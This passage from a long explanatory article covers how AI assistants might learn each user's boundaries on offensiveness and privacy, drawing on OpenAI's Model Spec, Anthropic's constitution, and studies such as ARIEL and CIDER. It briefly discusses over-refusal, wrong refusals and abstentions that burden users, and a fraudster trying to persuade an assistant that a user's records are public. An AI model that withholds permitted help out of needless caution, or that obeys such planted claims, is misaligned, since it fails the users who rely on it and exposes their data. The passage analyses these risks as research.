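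All of these rules describe OpenAI's goals, and the company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow them. There is also some evidence that giving a model a user profile weakens its safeguards.

### Claude's adjustable defaults

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, makes a similar division with fewer levels. A short list of hard constraints, including a ban on helping to create biological weapons or child sexual abuse material, applies whatever anyone says. Most other behavior is a default that operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can adjust, and users can adjust some of it within the limits the operator sets.

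A user can switch on crude language or profanity and ask for blunt or harsh feedback. A user talking about personal struggles can also switch off Claude's suggestions to seek professional help, provided there are no signs of danger.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. One practical difference for users is that OpenAI labels each principle with a level, which shows in advance whether they can change it. With Claude, more depends on how the model judges the request.

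### Three requests

Suppose a user wants an assistant that tells crude jokes. Under OpenAI's rules, a cue from context is enough for the model to swear, and a Claude user can simply ask for it. Racist jokes are different. Kirk and colleagues think a rebellious assistant may be acceptable, but they warn that a racist one risks serious harm to other people and to society. If the assistant is drafting a message to the user's coworkers, they may be offended by jokes the user finds funny. Under OpenAI's new text, the model should follow the social and professional norms of the setting.

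Another user tells her assistant that her address is public and that anyone who needs it may have it. The address is her own and sharing it is legal, so the assistant should normally do as she says. If she never said this and the assistant only saw her give the address to a florist, under OpenAI's guidance that counts as a single request and isn't evidence of a general preference. The assistant could then state its assumption or ask her. Cornelißen describes a similar example from the new text, in which an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user when the bank details on a bill have changed.

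Even her explicit statement has limits. If her sister moves in to escape a violent partner, the address also reveals where the sister lives.

**A dangerous act.** A third user plans to swim alone in the sea in January, does not consider this risky, and wants help without warnings. The user can reasonably ask the assistant to stop repeating a warning, but the swim is just as dangerous whatever the user thinks of it. OpenAI promises users of its consumer products easy access to safety-critical information. In the passages of the new text that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to raise consequences the user may have overlooked. But the model should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

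The assistant should therefore explain the danger of cold water once, clearly, and then help plan the swim. Anthropic's constitution supports this, since it generally favors autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the person who chooses it. The answer changes if the swimmer wants to bring a small child. It also changes if the swimmer is 15, because OpenAI's separate principles for users under 18 call for the model to involve a trusted adult where safety is at stake.

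### Stricter on a hint, looser only on request

The florist example raises the question of how much evidence an assistant needs before it changes a user's boundary. Under one possible rule, the assistant may adopt a stricter boundary on slight evidence but a looser one only when the user explicitly asks. If Ingrid complains about unwanted calls, that would be enough for the assistant to stop giving out her number, but Paul would have to say outright that his number is fine to share.

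The rationale is that the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let p be the probability that the user would want an item shared, Cₛ the cost of sharing it wrongly, and C_w the cost of withholding it wrongly. Sharing has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)Cₛ < pC_w, which means

p > Cₛ / (Cₛ + C_w)

If sending an address wrongly is nine times as bad as withholding it wrongly, the assistant should share it only when it is more than 90% sure the user would want that. A couple of past messages will rarely make it that sure, but a clear statement from the user usually will.

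There is also a security reason. A fraudster who writes to Paul's assistant benefits from persuading it that Paul's records are public, but usually gains nothing by making it more careful. OpenAI's general safeguard is to give quoted text and tool outputs no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it.

Neither company seems to have adopted the full rule. Anthropic comes closest, since it asks Claude in its constitution to apply more scrutiny to requests that unlock behavior than to requests that it be more careful. But that instruction covers only requests, not what Claude may infer from hints. OpenAI's levels mostly don't distinguish loosening from tightening. A hint can loosen a guideline, as the pirate example shows, but it isn't enough to loosen or tighten a user-level default.

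OpenAI does require explicit requests for some changes, such as those with large side effects. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model may also take a particular political or other perspective only if asked, and should not infer that the user wants one from what it thinks the user would like to hear.

The main objection to the asymmetric rule is that too much caution also does harm. If a paramedic asks which drugs an unconscious user takes, withholding the list could be far worse than revealing it. With the two harms swapped in the formula, the assistant should share even if it is only a little over 10% sure that the user would agree. The formula therefore supports caution about whichever mistake is worse, which is not always sharing too much.

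In an OpenAI example recounted by 日本時事新聞, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. It is a violation either to order at once, which ignores the earlier request, or to refuse outright, which takes that request too far. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a little before deciding.

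The asymmetric rule can also accumulate errors. Suppose an assistant misreads one remark in 50 as a wish for more privacy. After 200 remarks it will have added about four unwanted restrictions, and each will remain until the user notices and objects. Users may not notice, because often the only sign of a withheld message is that something they expected, such as a plumber's visit, doesn't happen. A better version would let slight evidence undo any restriction that was based on slight evidence. It would require an explicit statement only for disclosing more than the shared default allows, and only where wrongly disclosing information does more harm than wrongly withholding it.

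### Whose limits are they?

Fixed limits use words such as "extremist", "severe harm" and "private", which people also interpret differently. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's new text puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of "private personal information" as a purpose of root rules. Ingrid and Paul would disagree about what that covers. If OpenAI's staff decide, the complaint about developers and crowdworkers also applies to root rules, the one level where users cannot opt out.

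Relying on the law does not remove the problem, because governments also disagree about what counts as extremism or incitement, and some apply these words to peaceful opponents. A company that followed local law everywhere would build those governments' definitions into its assistant.

Defenders of fixed limits can reply that every alternative also imposes someone's concept on other people. Without limits, Paul's idea of what is private would govern his friend's news about her divorce, though she chose neither his idea nor OpenAI's. Kirk and colleagues accept that setting these limits involves subjective and contentious choices. The aim is then to keep the limits few, publish them, and let people contest them. OpenAI publishes its rules, and in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) it says it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". With the October 2026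 update, it also asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck.

This reply is convincing for the most extreme cases, since people who disagree widely about what is offensive still agree that an assistant should not produce child abuse material. The reply is less convincing for the second tier, where the public can comment but the company decides.

One way to judge a limit in that tier is to ask whether its defenders can justify it without using the disputed word. For example, they can explain why an assistant should not tell a violent man where his former partner lives, even to someone who considers all addresses public, because she is in danger whatever "private" means. A ban on crude jokes between a user and an assistant has no comparable justification if the only complaint is that the jokes are offensive, so it is better as a default that the user can switch off.

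## How much people's boundaries differ, and how steady they are

Disagreement about what is offensive gives an assistant something to learn only if it comes from different boundaries rather than random variation in people's answers. Researchers can tell the two apart by asking everyone the same questions twice. If everyone had the same boundaries and their answers varied only at random, they would contradict themselves about as often as they contradicted each other.

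### Similarity judgments about animals and politicians

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, ran this test with 1,799 people in the United States. Half judged animals and half judged American politicians. Each participant got one target, such as a finch, and saw every pair of the nine other animals. For each pair, they chose the animal more similar to the target, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Every question came up twice, and each time the participant also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree.

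People gave the same answer both times on 88% of the questions. Two different people agreed only 50% of the time on average, so carelessness cannot explain most of the disagreement.

The 50% figure is odd, however. When a question has two possible answers, two random people agree about half the time if opinion splits evenly, and more often if it doesn't. An average of 50% would mean that almost every question split people evenly, yet Marti and colleagues also report answers that almost nobody else gave. They report averages as low as 33% for some concepts, which simple agreement between pairs could not produce. The 50% figure may measure something stricter than simple agreement, or it may exaggerate the disagreement.

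Their main result comes instead from grouping people who answered alike. The statistical method gives each group its own pattern of likely answers and sets the noise so that two members of a group agree 88% of the time, as often as one person's repeated answers agree. It starts with all participants in one group, then moves them between groups to find the division that best explains the answers. It penalizes each extra group, so it separates people only when noise poorly explains their differences. With up to 100 people per target, it found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician.

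Some variants of a concept will be too rare to appear among 100 people. To estimate how many, Marti and colleagues borrowed a formula that ecologists use to count species they haven't seen. In its basic form, it is

total ≈ S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

where n is the number of people, S is the number of groups found, f₁ is the number of groups with one member, and f₂ is the number with two. If 100 people fall into ten groups, of which four have one member and two have two, the formula adds about four unseen groups. The estimates for different words ran from about 5 to 50, and Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants.

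A second experiment asked about features instead of similarity. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the same animals and politicians. Another 1,000 then said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to two of the animals or two of the politicians, again answering every question twice. Their two answers matched 86% of the time, and the method found 6 to 11 groups for each animal and 6 to 16 for each politician. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

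Marti and colleagues acknowledge that these people may disagree about what "graceful" means rather than about seals. This possibility matters more for an assistant, because "offensive" is also a judgment that people apply to a case. Some groups may also differ only in their threshold for saying "yes". Verheyen and Storms let each student have a personal threshold, and never needed more than three groups for a category. The method of Marti and colleagues does not allow for personal thresholds, so it can put two people who rank the adjectives in the same order into different groups if one of them says "yes" more readily.

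### From similarity to boundaries

The first experiment asked people to compare things, not to decide which things a word covers. Two people can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale and still call exactly the same animals penguins. Their answers also had no consequences, whereas a judgment that something is private decides whether the assistant sends it, and may change with the recipient. We can therefore infer little about the number of variants of "private" from the number of variants of "penguin". Answers about politicians fell into more groups than answers about animals, which suggests that contested subjects divide people more, but comparing Obama with Nixon still doesn't require deciding whether a word applies.

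The linguist William Labov studied boundaries directly in 1973, using cups and bowls. He found that people switched from one word to the other at different combinations of height and width, and disagreed more about unusual shapes than about typical ones. His definition of "cup" includes a formula for the doubtful cases. Let r be how far the ratio of a vessel's width to its depth departs from 1. Up to a limit r_b, people call the vessel a cup. Between r_b and a higher limit r_t, the probability that they do so falls steadily:

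P(cup) = (r_t − r)/(r_t − r_b)

Adding a handle or using the vessel for hot drinks raises r_b, so a rather wide vessel with a handle can still be a cup. But the formula doesn't distinguish between half the population always saying "cup" and everyone saying it half the time, since both give a probability of one half.

Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, tried to separate disagreement caused by unclear cases from disagreement caused by different concepts. They had 253 people make cartoon faces look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible by adjusting one feature at a time. Another 684 people rated the emotions in those faces. As expected, the raters disagreed most about whether the ambiguous faces were positive or negative. But their ratings of how happy a face was varied more for the clearly happy faces than for the ambiguous ones. They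 agreed more on labels that plainly did not fit, such as "sad" for a happy face. If privacy works the same way, users will agree more about what is obviously not private than about how private a medical record is. Each person rated a face only once, though, so some of the variation may be noise.

### How broadly people apply words for harm

Research on concepts of harm is more relevant to "offensive" than research on concepts like cups or penguins. The psychologist Nick Haslam argues that concepts of harm have widened in recent decades, a trend he calls concept creep. Vertical creep extends a word to milder cases, and horizontal creep extends it to new kinds of cases, as when "bullying" spread from the schoolyard to the workplace. If people adopt the wider meanings at different rates, some will have broader concepts than others at any given time.

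McGrath and Haslam (2020), in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, measured these differences with short stories. They asked 350 Americans to rate, from 1 to 6, how strongly they agreed that each story was an example of bullying, mental disorder, prejudice or trauma. In one story, Arlene's colleagues still sometimes play pranks on her after she has asked them to stop. In another, 15-year-old Danny moves to a different state and has trouble making friends. Someone with a broad concept of trauma would count Danny's move as trauma.

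People who applied words such as "bullying" or "trauma" broadly tended to apply the others broadly too, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.47. An assistant that knew how broadly a user defined bullying could therefore guess slightly better how broadly they defined trauma, but even the highest correlation accounts for only about 22% of the variation. Knowing the user's political views would not help much more, since McGrath and Haslam found only weak to moderate links between broad concepts and liberalism, gender or concern for others.

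Tse and Haslam (2023), in *Individual differences in the expansiveness of mental disorder concepts*, developed two scales for how broadly people define mental disorder. One measures how severe a problem must be before someone calls it a disorder, and the other measures how many kinds of problem they include. Two users with the same overall breadth can score differently on each scale, so they can need different corrections.

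Differences in how people organize ordinary nouns also carry over from one subject to another. Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, asked 80 people questions such as whether a train is more like a motorcycle (another vehicle) or a platform (part of the same setting). People who grouped animals by kind tended to group objects by kind too, but the correlation was only 0.33. An assistant could use a link this weak for a first guess about a word the user has not yet judged, but it would still need the user's own judgments.

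### People seldom know that their usage is unusual

Marti and colleagues found that people expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, whether almost nobody did or about 80% did. Their guesses rose only for the most popular answers. Most people who gave a very unusual answer thought they were in the majority. Psychologists call this tendency the false consensus effect.

Ingrid is therefore unlikely to warn her assistant that she uses "private" more broadly than most people. She will probably say "keep my private things private" and assume that this covers her phone number. She sees nothing unusual in this instruction, so the assistant cannot take her silence as a sign that most people's definition suits her.

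People also interpret survey questions differently. Duan and Lupyan describe follow-up interviews about a US Census Bureau question asking whether people had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. About half the respondents had counted only puffs they inhaled, and the rest had counted every puff. About 54% counted a cigarette after a single puff, while 23% counted only cigarettes they had finished. Across 37 concepts in such questions, only 51% of respondents shared the most common interpretation.

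However, people do know that they agree about some words more than others. In *Shades of confusion*, Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) had 485 people choose the color they most associated with each of 40 words and say how strongly they expected others to share the association. The choices varied little for "lemon" and a lot for "fairness", and people predicted fairly well whether others would share theirs. The two findings are compatible, because a person can know that "fairness" has no obvious color without knowing that their own choice is rare. Ingrid might well say, if asked, that people disagree about privacy and still think her view of phone numbers is the usual one.

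Murthy and colleagues also had pairs of people communicate concepts using colors. Pairs did badly at first with the more variable concepts but improved quickly as they settled on their own conventions. An assistant and a user might do the same if the user could see each misunderstanding, but that is harder when the assistant's mistake was not sending a message.

### Starting from people who judge alike

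The groups that Marti and colleagues found could help with the cold start. If an assistant already knows the common variants of a concept, it only has to work out which one a new user has. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the candidates, so finding the user's variant would take about four answers if there were ten equally common ones, and about five if there were thirty. Noisy answers or poorly chosen questions would raise these numbers. The assistant might still learn faster than in the earlier example, where it needed 20 judgments from Ingrid because it knew only the population's average and spread.

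This makes it likely that few users are wholly unlike everyone else, but the method does not guarantee it, because it allows groups of one person. The ecologists' formula predicts unseen variants partly because such groups turn up. The method could also divide a smooth range of opinion into groups, so a user near the edge of one group may have more in common with a neighbor in the next than with most members of their own. An assistant should therefore use a user's group only as a prior.

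### How often people repeat their own judgments

In both of these experiments people answered twice within one session, so they might have remembered their first answers. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 people label 50 texts as offensive or not, then label them again two weeks later. They agreed with their own earlier labels 74.4% of the time and with each other's 68.3% of the time. Another study led by Abercrombie found nearly the same self-agreement, 74.5%, for hate speech.

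The small gap between the two figures suggests that much of the disagreement was noise. Let a be the rate at which people agree with themselves, and s the share of texts on which two people would usually give the same label. If everyone is equally noisy on every text, two people will agree at the rate

sa + (1 − s)(1 − a)

For offensive texts, s is about 0.875, so two people's usual judgments would differ on about one text in eight, although their actual labels differed on nearly one in three. This estimate is rough because it comes from 16 people and real noise is not spread evenly.

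People change their answers more often on borderline cases. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh explain that people's thresholds, and even the version of a concept they bring to mind, can vary from one occasion to the next. A small shift changes the answer only when a case is near the boundary. Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so people would probably be more consistent about the messages in an ordinary inbox. But an assistant needs the most help with borderline cases, where a user's answers are least steady.

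Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that comparing the two kinds of agreement would distinguish disagreements caused by real differences in perspective from those caused by ambiguous texts. But when experts sorted the texts by hand into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, they often disagreed, and their final labels did not match the pattern of agreement. An assistant cannot yet rely on this method to decide which disagreements to learn from.

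People may also answer confidently and later change their answer. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), people judging whether one sentence follows from another could choose several labels, but they chose only one in 83% of responses. When Abercrombie and colleagues tested the same kind of task, annotators repeated their own labels only 72.6% of the time.

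People may also be more consistent in where they draw distinctions than in what they call them. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports that an expert who analyzed three Sumerian myths twice, months apart, divided them in much the same places but labeled the parts differently. This is only weak evidence because it comes from a single reader.

### Self-consistency as a ceiling

If a user would answer the same question differently next week, no assistant can predict every answer. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, show how to calculate the limit. They define a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they judged the same case many times without remembering their earlier answers. Let p be the chance that a single answer differs from it. When there are two possible answers, people contradict themselves if exactly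 one of their two answers differs from the primary label. The rate of self-contradiction, r, is therefore 2p(1 − p), which gives

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2

For hate speech, r was 25.5%, so p is 15%. Even an assistant that knew the user's primary label for every case would match only 85% of the user's new answers. The table applies the formula to several studies. Its last row comes from *Analyzing Privacy Dynamics within Groups using Gamified Auctions* (2025), in which people chose whether to share pictures.

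| Judgment | When people answered again | Agreement with themselves | Best possible prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of animals or politicians | Same session | 88% | 94% |
| Features of animals or politicians | Same session | 86% | 92% |
| Whether a text is offensive | Two weeks later | 74.4% | 85% |
| Whether to share a picture | Next round of a game | 92% | 96% |

An assistant that correctly predicted 80% of a user's judgments about offensive texts like these would be within five points of the best possible score. Researchers can raise the best possible score by asking each question several times and testing predictions against the most common answer.

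A shared default can't score as high, because it also fails wherever users' primary labels differ. Gordon and colleagues examined a well-known task of detecting toxic comments, on which classifiers score up to 0.95 against the majority label, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even a classifier that always matched the majority scored only 0.73 when they compared its predictions with each annotator's estimated primary label. Personalization could raise that score toward 1, but only if the assistant learned each person's judgments.

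The evidence on privacy is less direct. People in the picture-sharing study made the same choice in both rounds in 588 of 640 cases, but the rounds were part of one group game, so the second was not an independent retest. Their choices also matched each other more often than they matched what people had said beforehand. Of the 223 pictures that people had said they were "very unlikely" to share, they shared 57 in both rounds.

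What people say about sharing can also be a poor guide to what they do months later. According to *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, researchers asked people in a 2022 survey whether they would donate their social media data in hypothetical situations, then invited the same people to donate it nine months later. The correlation between what they said and what they did was only 0.28. Some may have changed their minds, and others may have found a real request different from an imagined one.

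People's choices can also look inconsistent when they are not. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) describes a participant whose decisions a model predicted correctly only 50% of the time. This person avoided mainstream social media for security but often searched for their own name online, and switched between anonymity and their real name. Searching for your own name is a way to check what strangers can find out about you, so these choices may conflict less than they seem to. If this person gave the same answers when asked the same questions again, that would suggest a steady boundary that the model had failed to find.

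## Whether one user's privacy decisions can be predicted

Early privacy assistants had few judgments from each user, so they drew on other people's. Those that managed phone apps grouped users with similar preferences, created a privacy profile for each group, and used it to set a new user's permissions. Later ones predicted each decision from features such as the app, the device and the type of permission. Flemings and colleagues point out that these methods required many users to upload their decisions to a central place, and that a program built for one setting was hard to adapt to another.

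Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, combined this kind of borrowing with in-context learning. They asked 205 people whether an assistant could share particular data with a particular tool, such as passport details with a travel-booking service. A language model then predicted each person's decisions from that person's earlier ones and from suggestions made by collaborative filtering, a method that predicts someone's answers from those of people who have given similar answers. The model was right 85.1% of the time with both, and 84.4% of the time with only the person's own decisions.

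The test left out many of the harder cases. Participants could give a permanent answer, "always" or "never", or decide for that occasion and have the assistant ask again next time. On average they gave permanent answers to only about 45% of requests, and Wu and colleagues scored the predictions on those alone. Of the permanent answers, 69% were approvals, so an assistant that approved every request would have been right 69% of the time. Given only facts about the user, such as age, education and attitude to privacy, the model was right 66.9% of the time. Adding the user's decisions on one to four earlier tasks raised this to 77.7%.

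Accuracy also varied widely between users. One participant was generally willing to share data about travel, health and the home but not about finance, shopping or social life. The model predicted this person's decisions correctly 49% of the time, apparently because it applied what it had learned from one group of topics to the other. The person's preferences may have been entirely consistent, but a general impression of how willing they were to share was not enough to predict their decisions.

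### How ARIEL reasons from a past decision

Flemings and colleagues tried to replace general impressions with explicit rules. Their system, ARIEL, checks whether one of the user's past decisions entails the same decision about a new request, meaning that anyone who made the first would have to make the second.

Each request has the five parameters of contextual integrity. One of them, the subject, is always the user, so ARIEL ignores it. For each of the other four, ARIEL has a language model build a ladder of levels from less to more risky.

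| Parameter | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Data type | Least sensitive | Most sensitive |
| Sender | Most authority to pass the data on | Least authority |
| Recipient | Most trusted | Least trusted |
| Condition of sharing | Strong safeguards and a relevant purpose | Weak safeguards and little relevance |

The model builds separate ladders for each user. If a user has let their parents see something but refused to let friends see it, the model puts parents on a lower level than friends. Where the user's decisions give no guidance, the model uses its general knowledge of what people find sensitive or whom they trust. One user's ladder for data types had six levels, from public information about nobody in particular to health and medical data.

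When a new request arrives, ARIEL looks for past requests that differ from it in at most one parameter. Giving a bank a Social Security number to open an account is too different from giving it to a tax official to file a return, because both the recipient and the purpose have changed. For each past request that is close enough, the language model places the two differing values on the relevant ladder, and ARIEL applies two rules:

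- If the user approved the past request, approve a new one on the same level or a lower one.
- If the user refused the past request, refuse a new one on the same level or a higher one.

Suppose a user gave a bank their full Social Security number to open an account, and the same bank now asks for part of it for the same purpose. The two requests differ only in data type. Part of the number is less sensitive than the whole, so the earlier approval also covers the new request. The table shows what each possible past decision implies, assuming the full number is at a higher sensitivity level.

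| Past decision | New request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the full number | Part of the number | Approve |
| Refused part of the number | The full number | Refuse |
| Approved part of the number | The full number | Nothing follows |
| Refused the full number | Part of the number | Nothing follows |

Several past requests may settle the new one in different ways. ARIEL counts each as one vote and follows the majority. If the vote is tied, or no past request settles the matter, it returns "undetermined" and passes the request to the user. The user can trace any automatic decision back to the past requests behind it, which is difficult when a language model gives only an answer.

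The rules are accurate only if the ladders are. A ladder with six levels has to put many different things on the same level, and the rules treat everything on one level as equally risky. If the full and partial numbers were both on a level for "sensitive personal information", approving the partial number would also release the full one. A single ladder also cannot represent a user whose ordering depends on the recipient. Flemings and colleagues give the example of someone who considers their income more sensitive than their Social Security number when dealing with a parent, but less sensitive with a friend.

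### The results of the test

Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on two existing surveys. One asked people what a smart-home voice assistant could share, with whom and under what conditions. The other asked about student data, such as whether a professor could tell parents about poor grades. They used answers from 500 people in the smart-home survey and 302 in the student data survey. For each person, they treated 60 answers as past decisions and another 10 as new requests to predict.

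The table gives GPT-5's F1 scores on approvals, along with the share of requests each method answered.

| Method | Smart home: F1 | Smart home: answered | Education: F1 | Education: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own sense of norms | 27.1% | 100% | 62.9% | 100% |
| Norms taken from the survey | 58.4% | 100% | 51.2% | 100% |
| The user's past decisions in the prompt | 79.0% | 100% | 74.0% | 100% |
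| The same, with "undetermined" allowed | 80.0% | 98% | 74.4% | 98% |
| ARIEL | 87.4% | 76% | 84.8% | 53% |

Norms were poor predictors of users' decisions on the smart-home requests. Users would approve about 35% of the requests, so an assistant that approved everything would score about 52%. GPT-5 scored only 27.1% when it relied on its own sense of norms, and giving it the norms found in the survey raised its score to just above that of approving everything. Adding the user's past decisions to the prompt improved the score much more.

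The smart-home participants answered on a five-point scale, and Flemings and colleagues dropped the neutral answers, so the test probably left out many borderline cases that an assistant would face. They also did not test the cold start, and 60 past decisions is far more than most users will have made in their first week. When they cut the number to 20, ARIEL's score on approvals fell by only 3.4 points with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 8.8 for prompting. But ARIEL also found fewer past requests to reason from, so it left more decisions to the user.

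### How much of the gain comes from abstaining

ARIEL cut the error on approvals by up to 40.6%. The largest cut came with GPT-5 on the education data, where prompting with "undetermined" allowed scored 74.4% and ARIEL scored 84.8%. The gap to a perfect score therefore shrank from 25.6 points to 15.2.

However, each score counts only the requests that the method decided, so a method can score higher by leaving harder requests undecided. Prompting decided 98% of requests and ARIEL decided 53%. Across all the models and both surveys, ARIEL left between 24% and 47% of requests undecided.

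Flemings and colleagues provide the figures for a fairer comparison, because they also scored plain prompting on just those requests that ARIEL answered.

| Survey and model | Prompting, all requests | Prompting, requests ARIEL answered | ARIEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart home, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.8% | 87.0% | 87.2% |
| Smart home, GPT-5 | 79.0% | 85.7% | 87.4% |
| Smart home, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.4% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
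| Education, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.9% | 78.7% | 84.1% |
| Education, GPT-5 | 74.0% | 82.0% | 84.8% |
| Education, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 81.8% | 84.0% |

On the same requests, ARIEL's lead over plain prompting ranges from 0.1 to 5.4 points. For GPT-5 on the education data, the lead is 2.8 points, which cuts the error by about 16% instead of 40.6%. On the smart-home data, GPT-5 gained 8.4 points, of which 6.7 came from setting the harder requests aside and 1.7 from deciding the rest by rule. The rules may help small models more. Gemma 3 4B, which can run on a user's own device, gained 13 and 17 points over prompting with "undetermined" allowed, but the comparison on the same requests covers only the large models.

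Identifying when to abstain is still valuable. GPT-5 with plain prompting scored 60.4% on the smart-home requests that ARIEL left undecided, so those requests were hard to predict. GPT-5 could not identify such requests itself. Even when the prompt allowed it to answer "undetermined", it gave that answer for only 79 of 5,000 smart-home requests.

Other ways of choosing when to abstain may work as well. Wu and colleagues had their model rate its confidence in each prediction. Keeping only the most confident predictions raised accuracy from 85.1% to 94.4%, but the assistant then decided only about 26% of requests. A good test of ARIEL's ladders would compare them with a confidence cutoff set to decide the same share of requests.

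Abstaining also takes up the user's time. An assistant that received ten requests a day would return two or three to the user at ARIEL's abstention rate for smart-home requests, and nearly five at its rate for education. Users may accept this for bank details, but they would soon tire of it for restaurant bookings.

### Housemates and users who contradict themselves

Flemings and colleagues examined 20 errors made by ARIEL and 20 made by prompting the model to write out its reasoning, all on the smart-home data with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 14 of the 20 prompting errors, the model had treated two things as equivalent when the user might not. For example, one user had let close friends and parents see their contacts, and the model approved housemates too on the grounds that they were similar recipients, although people are not always friends with their housemates.

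ARIEL also had trouble when the recipients were housemates. Half of its errors came from badly built ladders, often because a recipient appeared only once or twice among the user's past decisions. A single decision about housemates is weak evidence of how far a user trusts them, so the model has to guess their level on the ladder, and ARIEL then applies its rules as if the guess were correct. ARIEL escalates when it finds no past request that settles the matter, but an uncertain ladder does not trigger escalation.

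In another five of ARIEL's errors, the user's answers appeared to contradict each other. One person refused to let a voice assistant share bank details with finance apps for making transactions, then approved sharing the same details with the same apps for no stated purpose. This may have been a slip, or the participant may have imagined a harmless purpose when the question gave none. ARIEL cannot distinguish the two. Slips matter more in ARIEL than in a method that averages over many judgments, because one mistaken approval can release everything lower on the same ladder unless other past decisions outvote it. Flemings and colleagues suggest that ARIEL could escalate whenever past decisions conflict, instead of taking a vote.

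Users may also no longer defend a decision they made in the past. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, collected 307 people's decisions about phone-app permissions, such as whether a messaging app could use their location. GPT-4o matched their decisions 70.4% of the time when given a short statement of each person's preferences, and 66.5% of the time without it. The researchers then showed people some of the model's decisions with its reasons. In the 611 cases where the person and the model had disagreed about whether to allow access at all, people now sided with the model 48.6% of the time and against it 42.1% of the time, and were unsure about the rest.

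Participants changed their minds more readily towards caution. When the model had refused something they had allowed outright, they accepted its decision 59.8% of the time, but only 27.3% of the time when it had allowed something they had refused. Some had probably overlooked a fact about the app that was in the model's explanation. Others may have been persuaded by a fluent explanation because they saw an argument for the model's choice and none for their own. A prediction that differs from a past decision is not always a mistake, and an assistant that learns from past decisions will also learn from careless ones.

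### Nine versions of one message

ARIEL can share an item, withhold it or ask, but people often choose to share a less revealing version. To measure this in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo and colleagues wrote nine versions of each disclosure, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability, meaning how easily a reader could tell whom the message was about. In one of their 60 scenarios, someone tells a mutual friend about the new daily routine of Emily, who has survived violence from a partner. In the vaguest version, the sender says only that a friend is settling into a healthier routine. In the most revealing one, the sender names Emily, says she jogs in the park every morning and reveals where she goes for support.

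Each of the 169 participants judged up to ten scenarios and said yes or no to every version of each one. The table shows how often they said yes. The figures come from Guo and colleagues' *CIDER*, which uses the same judgments.

| Level of detail | Not identifiable | Partly identifiable | Fully identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 74% | 57% | 37% |
| Moderately detailed | 68% | 51% | 33% |
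| Very detailed | 56% | 44% | 29% |

In 72% of cases, the participant accepted some versions and rejected others. An assistant that could only send everything or nothing would be partly wrong in all of these cases. When the information was about someone else, identifying the person had about three times as strong an effect as adding detail. When senders shared their own information, the two effects were about equal.

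Two people who judged the same scenario under the same conditions gave the same answer on 59% of the versions. That is only slightly more than the roughly 54% expected if people had answered independently at the average rates in the table. One person's answers in two different scenarios matched on 64% of versions. A person's answers in another scenario therefore predicted their decisions slightly better than someone else's answers to the same question did, but neither predicted them well.

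### Predicting the whole boundary

For *CIDER*, Guo and colleagues had 12 language models predict all nine of a user's answers in a new scenario. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best, getting 72.5% of answers right after seeing six of the user's earlier scenarios. It got 61.9% right without them, and always answering yes would have scored about 50%. Each participant judged a scenario only once, so nobody knows how close 72.5% is to the best possible score.

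The researchers also varied how much the model could see of the six earlier scenarios, which helps to show where the improvement came from.

| What GPT-5.4 saw of the user's six earlier scenarios | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.9% |
| The yes and no answers alone | 65.9% |
| The answers and each version's levels of detail and identifiability | 68.7% |
| The answers and the full text of scenarios and messages | 72.5% |

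The user's answers alone can reveal little more than how often they say yes. Adding the levels shows whether detail or identifiability bothers them, and adding the full text shows who was telling whom about what. Each addition improved the predictions by three or four points. However, most of the small models did little or no better with the full text than with the levels. This is unfortunate because a small model on the user's own device is the one that could learn these things without sending them to a company.

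Giving a model a user's history can reduce wrong refusals but increase wrong approvals, a shift that overall accuracy does not show. For the most detailed and identifiable version, GPT-5.4 without any history wrongly predicted a refusal for 91% of the users who would have accepted it. With six earlier scenarios as history, that rate fell to 55%, but wrong approvals, which are harder to undo, rose from 2% to 10% of the users who would have refused. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model for which history reduced both kinds of error on all nine versions, so more history does not necessarily lead to more oversharing.

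Guo and colleagues also compared GPT-5.4's predictions with the average answer of other people who had judged the same scenario under the same conditions. The prediction was closer to the user's own answers in 68% of cases and further away in 28%. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because an average can be further from users' answers than the majority answer would be. If 60% of other people accept a version, their average is 0.6, which is 0.4 away from a yes and 0.6 away from a no. If users accept it at the same rate, the average error is 0.48. A shared default must either send the version or not, and one that sent it would be wrong for only 40% of users.

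### Letting an AI do the telling

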